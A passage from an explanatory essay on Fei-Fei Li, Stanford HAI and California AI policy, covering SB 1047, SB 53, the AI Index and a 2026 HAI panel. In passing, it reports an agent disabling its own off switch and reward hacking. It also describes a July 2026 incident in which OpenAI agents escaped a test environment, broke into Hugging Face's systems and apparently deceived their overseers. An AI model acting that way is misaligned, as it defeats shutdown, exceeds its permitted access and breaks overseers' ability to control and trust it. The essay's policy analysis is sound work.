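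Both complaints are accurate, but neither is a strong reason to support or oppose SB 1047, because a legislature can pass more than one law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes, including fake sexual images and deceptive election material, less than two weeks before he decided on SB 1047. So SB 1047 did not keep lawmakers from passing the deepfake bills that session. This is only one case, but it counts against Li's claim that talk of extreme risks distracts lawmakers from present harms.

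### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This resembles Li's complaint that the threshold was arbitrary. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which in effect rejects the narrow reading.

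Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models to write a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

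The report is much clearer about evidence than Li's slogan. It says that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions as well as observed harms, and it lists modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among the proper sources. For example, it argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The report also uses the history of tobacco, whose makers knew more about its dangers than the public did, to argue that AI companies should disclose what they learn about their products.

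The draft expressed uncertainty about whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks were right, but said that if they were, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. The calculation of expected deaths in the previous section rests on the same reasoning. The final report added that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since March.

All this fits the broad reading and contradicts the narrow one. It is also the best evidence that Li accepts the broad reading, because she put her name to the draft only weeks after her *Financial Times* article. The evidence is not conclusive, since she was one of three people who led the group, others helped write the report, and she may have accepted sentences she would not have chosen. Still, anyone who quotes "science, not science fiction" as a reason to ignore dangers that have not happened has to explain why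 she co-led a report that recommends preparing for them.

The draft pleased people on both sides of the fight over SB 1047. Wiener welcomed it as building on the debate his bill had started, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticized the bill, found it promising. The draft took no position on any particular bill, which made agreement easier.

### What went into SB 53

Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025, which originally contained whistleblower protections and another attempt at CalCompute. After the final report came out, he added rules on transparency and safety incident reporting, both of which the working group had recommended. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

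| | SB 1047, July 2024 text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written, with a copy for a state office | Published |
| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No |
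| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The working group's influence is clearest in the law's disclosure requirements for companies. California Compute's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li*, an unofficial profile, credits Li as a co-author of the framework underlying the law. That is reasonable if "framework" means the report, but the report also recommended outside evaluation of models, which the law does not require.

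SB 53 removed most of what Li had objected to in 2024. It has no kill switch, and its revenue test spares universities and start-ups the heaviest duties. But it does not address bias or deepfakes, and the dangers it covers are still mostly in the future. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident in which a model escapes the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish how they assess that risk, even if no such incident has ever occurred.

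## What HAI's publications and other leaders say about loss of control

John Etchemendy, Li's co-director in HAI's early years, has dismissed the idea of runaway AI more firmly than she has. The two disagreed about it in a 2024 joint interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

### Etchemendy's argument from biology

Robinson brought up the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that human and machine intelligence would merge in a "singularity" by 2045. He also asked whether an artificial system could ever have genuine intelligence, thoughts or emotions. "I think the answer is actually no," Etchemendy said. He argued that people get their desires and goals from their biology, and that AI has captured only the information-processing part of human life. He called the 2045 date "insane" and doubted that the singularity would ever come.

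To her own surprise, Li defended Kurzweil. She took him to mean the point at which the technology becomes powerful enough to disrupt society, and she agreed with Robinson that this point had already arrived. Etchemendy thought she was being too generous. He took Kurzweil to mean an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence, and he said, "I deny that."

Li ranks dangers by urgency, so she can allow that extinction is possible and still put present harms first. Etchemendy makes a claim about what machines can become that, if true, rules out runaway AI. If the claim is false, his argument gives no other reason to put present harms first.

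The argument depends on what counts as a goal, because a system can work towards a result without wanting it, as the website agent did when it disabled its off switch in the earlier example. Etchemendy himself described how AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, won after making a move so strange that expert players thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo could beat its opponent without feeling any ambition.

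Self-improvement is a separate question that has little to do with biology. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to design a better successor, and each new system works twice as fast as the one before. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and even an endless series would take only 24 months in total. If each improvement is also three times as hard to find as the last, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Real systems would also need chips and time for experiments. Whether AI progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on how fast research speeds up compared with how fast it gets harder. The system needs no desires of its own, since people can assign it the research.

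Etchemendy said people must be vigilant about military systems "doing what we intend them to do", and recalled the Iranian airliner that an American warship with the automated Aegis weapons system shot down in 1988. The example is imperfect, because the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked and that the crew had misread its data. Still, his worry that machines may depart from their users' intentions is close to the worry about loss of control, though it does not involve superintelligence.

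He wanted regulation to be "very light-handed and informed", though he admitted that leaving social media unregulated had not worked out well. Li, who was co-director at the time, then separated her opinions on regulation from the institute's work. She said that she and Etchemendy, as heads of HAI, worked with government mainly on resources for universities and the public sector, while on regulation "we all have personal opinion".

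### What the AI Index counts

The AI Index, HAI's yearly report, is a poor guide to what the institute's leaders think. Its editors describe it as an independent initiative at the institute. Its steering committee includes Landay, Wald and Brynjolfsson, but also Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Still, the editors choose what to measure and what to put first, and their treatment of extreme risk has changed.

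The 2024 edition came close to Li's position. Its chapter on responsible AI listed as a highlight that extreme risks are difficult to analyse. The editors described a debate between people worried about immediate problems, such as algorithmic discrimination, and people worried about existential threats. They found it hard to tell which claims had a scientific basis, and contrasted tangible present risks with theoretical existential ones. This was a fair description of the evidence at the time, though a risk can be theoretical without being unlikely.

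The 2025 edition's main finding on responsible AI was that few large developers put their models through standard safety tests, while reported incidents were rising. It described new tests such as HELM Safety, which HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models built, as a promising remedy.

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, nearly all leading developers publish their scores on capability tests, but reporting on safety and other responsible AI tests "remains spotty". Documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. None of the report's fifteen main takeaways mentions extinction or loss of control.

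The chapter on responsible AI includes a survey of business leaders that the Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In it, 44% considered "autonomous/unintended system actions" a relevant risk for their organization, and 29% were actively working to reduce it. The survey had not offered that answer the year before. The editors also counted papers at six leading AI conferences, which in 2025 accepted 641 on security and safety, 23% more than in 2024, and 462 on fairness and bias. Both counts grew, so researchers at these conferences were not neglecting one topic for the other.

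The incident count is harder to interpret because more people used AI in 2025, so more things could go wrong, and journalists may have become better at noticing incidents. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organizations that reported any incident stayed at 8%, although those that had incidents tended to have more of them. The count also cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, since a year without one produces the same data whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

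The AI Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, warned that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. HAI's scholars have called for independent testing for years. In the HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its models. A researcher who gets a chatbot to misbehave in order to report the flaw may be breaking the company's terms of use. They asked policymakers for a "safe harbor", legal protection for people who do such work in good faith, so that companies do not "grade their own homework". Bengio had used the same phrase in defence of SB 1047.

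### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Several people who wrote that brief also helped develop the idea of marginal risk, which is behind much of HAI's work on open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot explains how a disease spreads no better than a library book does, it adds almost no risk.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere set out a method for judging the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add. An analyst first names a specific threat, then asks how large it was without open models and how well existing defences worked. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.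 The researchers reviewed earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to determine the marginal risk in several areas.

The previous section's invented virus test shows why this is useful. In that test, 20 of 50 students succeeded with the AI model and 2 of 50 with a search engine. The 40% success rate overstates what the model added, which was 36 percentage points. If 18 students had succeeded with the search engine alone, the model would have added only 4 points, and banning it would have done little good.

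Someone worried about catastrophic risk can object that the baseline moves. Suppose each year's best open model helps another 2 students in 50, and analysts always compare it with the previous year's. Each release adds only 4 percentage points, which looks tolerable, but after ten years the total is 40 points, an increase nobody approved. By then it is too late to recall the weights. Analysts could avoid this by also measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022.

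The finding that evidence was insufficient is a good reason not to claim that open models have made biological attacks much easier, but it does not justify assuming they have not. Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Open models also have a safety benefit that a comparison of misuse leaves out. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model, Russ Altman, a senior fellow at HAI, told the institute that such models let academics "inspect, assess, evaluate, and improve" existing methods independently. A university researcher studying why a model deceives people needs access to its internal numbers, which companies rarely give outsiders for closed models. The same access lets other people remove a model's safeguards, so the benefit does not cancel the risk.

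### Criticism of the institute

Hinton, Bengio and Marcus directed the objections described in earlier sections at Li's arguments, not at HAI, but Marcus has also criticized HAI's work. In 2021 HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation models" for large general-purpose AI. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that these models were too unreliable to be a foundation for anything. The center's researchers had partly anticipated this criticism, writing in their original report that a poorly built foundation is a recipe for disaster. Both sides were discussing whether the models were reliable enough to trust, not whether they could cause extinction.

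A critic could more easily complain that HAI pays too little attention to extreme risk. In November 2026, the institute awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams for projects in medicine, science, law and education. That month's conference, covered in Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, was about spreading AI's benefits through better decisions on governance, work and education. But HAI also organized a conference with the Hoover Institution on how governments should regulate AI, and the first day dealt mainly with catastrophic risks.

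### "Genuine cause for concern"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). In September, the heads of both companies warned of serious risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Their warnings revived the argument over whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity.

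HAI took up the question about a week later in *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, published on 22 September, an account of a discussion Wald moderated between three Stanford scholars. He began with a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Diyi Yang, a computer scientist and HAI faculty affiliate, said researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to its objective instead of doing what its developers wanted. She was struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period, and thought this showed how little researchers understand about the incentives that shape such groups.

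Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist and HAI senior fellow, said that groups of large language models can develop properties that no single model has. If he is right, testing one agent, even thoroughly, might not show a developer how many agents will behave together. He said the science of these groups was only beginning and that monitoring would matter more as they grew more complicated.

Rob Reich was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception, which the research organizations METR and Redwood Research had described in their reports on the incident. Since nobody has a mature science for explaining how the most advanced models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." Reich is HAI's associate director, so a current leader of the institute has expressed worry about AI that evades its overseers. His concern does not contradict his remark in Paris that AI consciousness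 is science fiction, since an AI could deceive people without being conscious.

The incident casts some doubt on one of Li's replies to Hinton in 2023, that machines would not act alone because people are part of the process. People built the agents and set up the test, but the agents still got outside it.

The panelists' proposals included independent testing, more transparency, safety-first design, public oversight and much greater investment in understanding how AI behaves. Stanford HAI's list of remedies does not include a pause. The panelists thought that economic and geopolitical competition made slowing down difficult, but that doesn't settle whether a slowdown would be desirable.

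The guest commentary in AI Frontiers disputes part of that pessimism. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to code, messages and records of computing use. The inspectors would not need new technology to catch an unauthorized training run, and records of chip sales would help them look for hidden data centers. This reasonably answers the fear that China would cheat, but it does much less about the competition the HAI panel described, because both governments would first have to want the agreement.

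The discussion also covered whether a "kill switch" could make advanced AI safer, two years after Li objected to the one in SB 1047. The July incident suggests a limit to such switches. A company can shut down agents on its own computers, but that would not undo a break-in elsewhere. A switch would be most useful if someone noticed the problem early, so its value depends on the monitoring that Ganguli wanted.

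### The AI100 report

In November 2026, another group with ties to HAI used the words "science fiction" to make nearly the opposite point from Li's. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that one of the twelve takeaways of the panel's third report is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In the same sentence, the panel says existing ethical concerns need ever more attention, so it did not choose between the two camps.

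HAI hosts the AI100 study, but the findings are the panel's own. AI100 began in 2014, five years before HAI opened, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired this year's panel of twelve (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel included Peter Norvig, who signed the extinction statement in 2023.

The takeaways do not mention extinction. They are more specific about cybersecurity and military AI. The panel sees cybersecurity as a major risk for abuse and a possible way for powerful AI systems to cause real-world harm, and it says military AI has gone from speculation to a transformative force in active wars. The panel also concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. That record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of superintelligence by a particular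 date, and equally Etchemendy's confident dismissal of 2045 as "insane".
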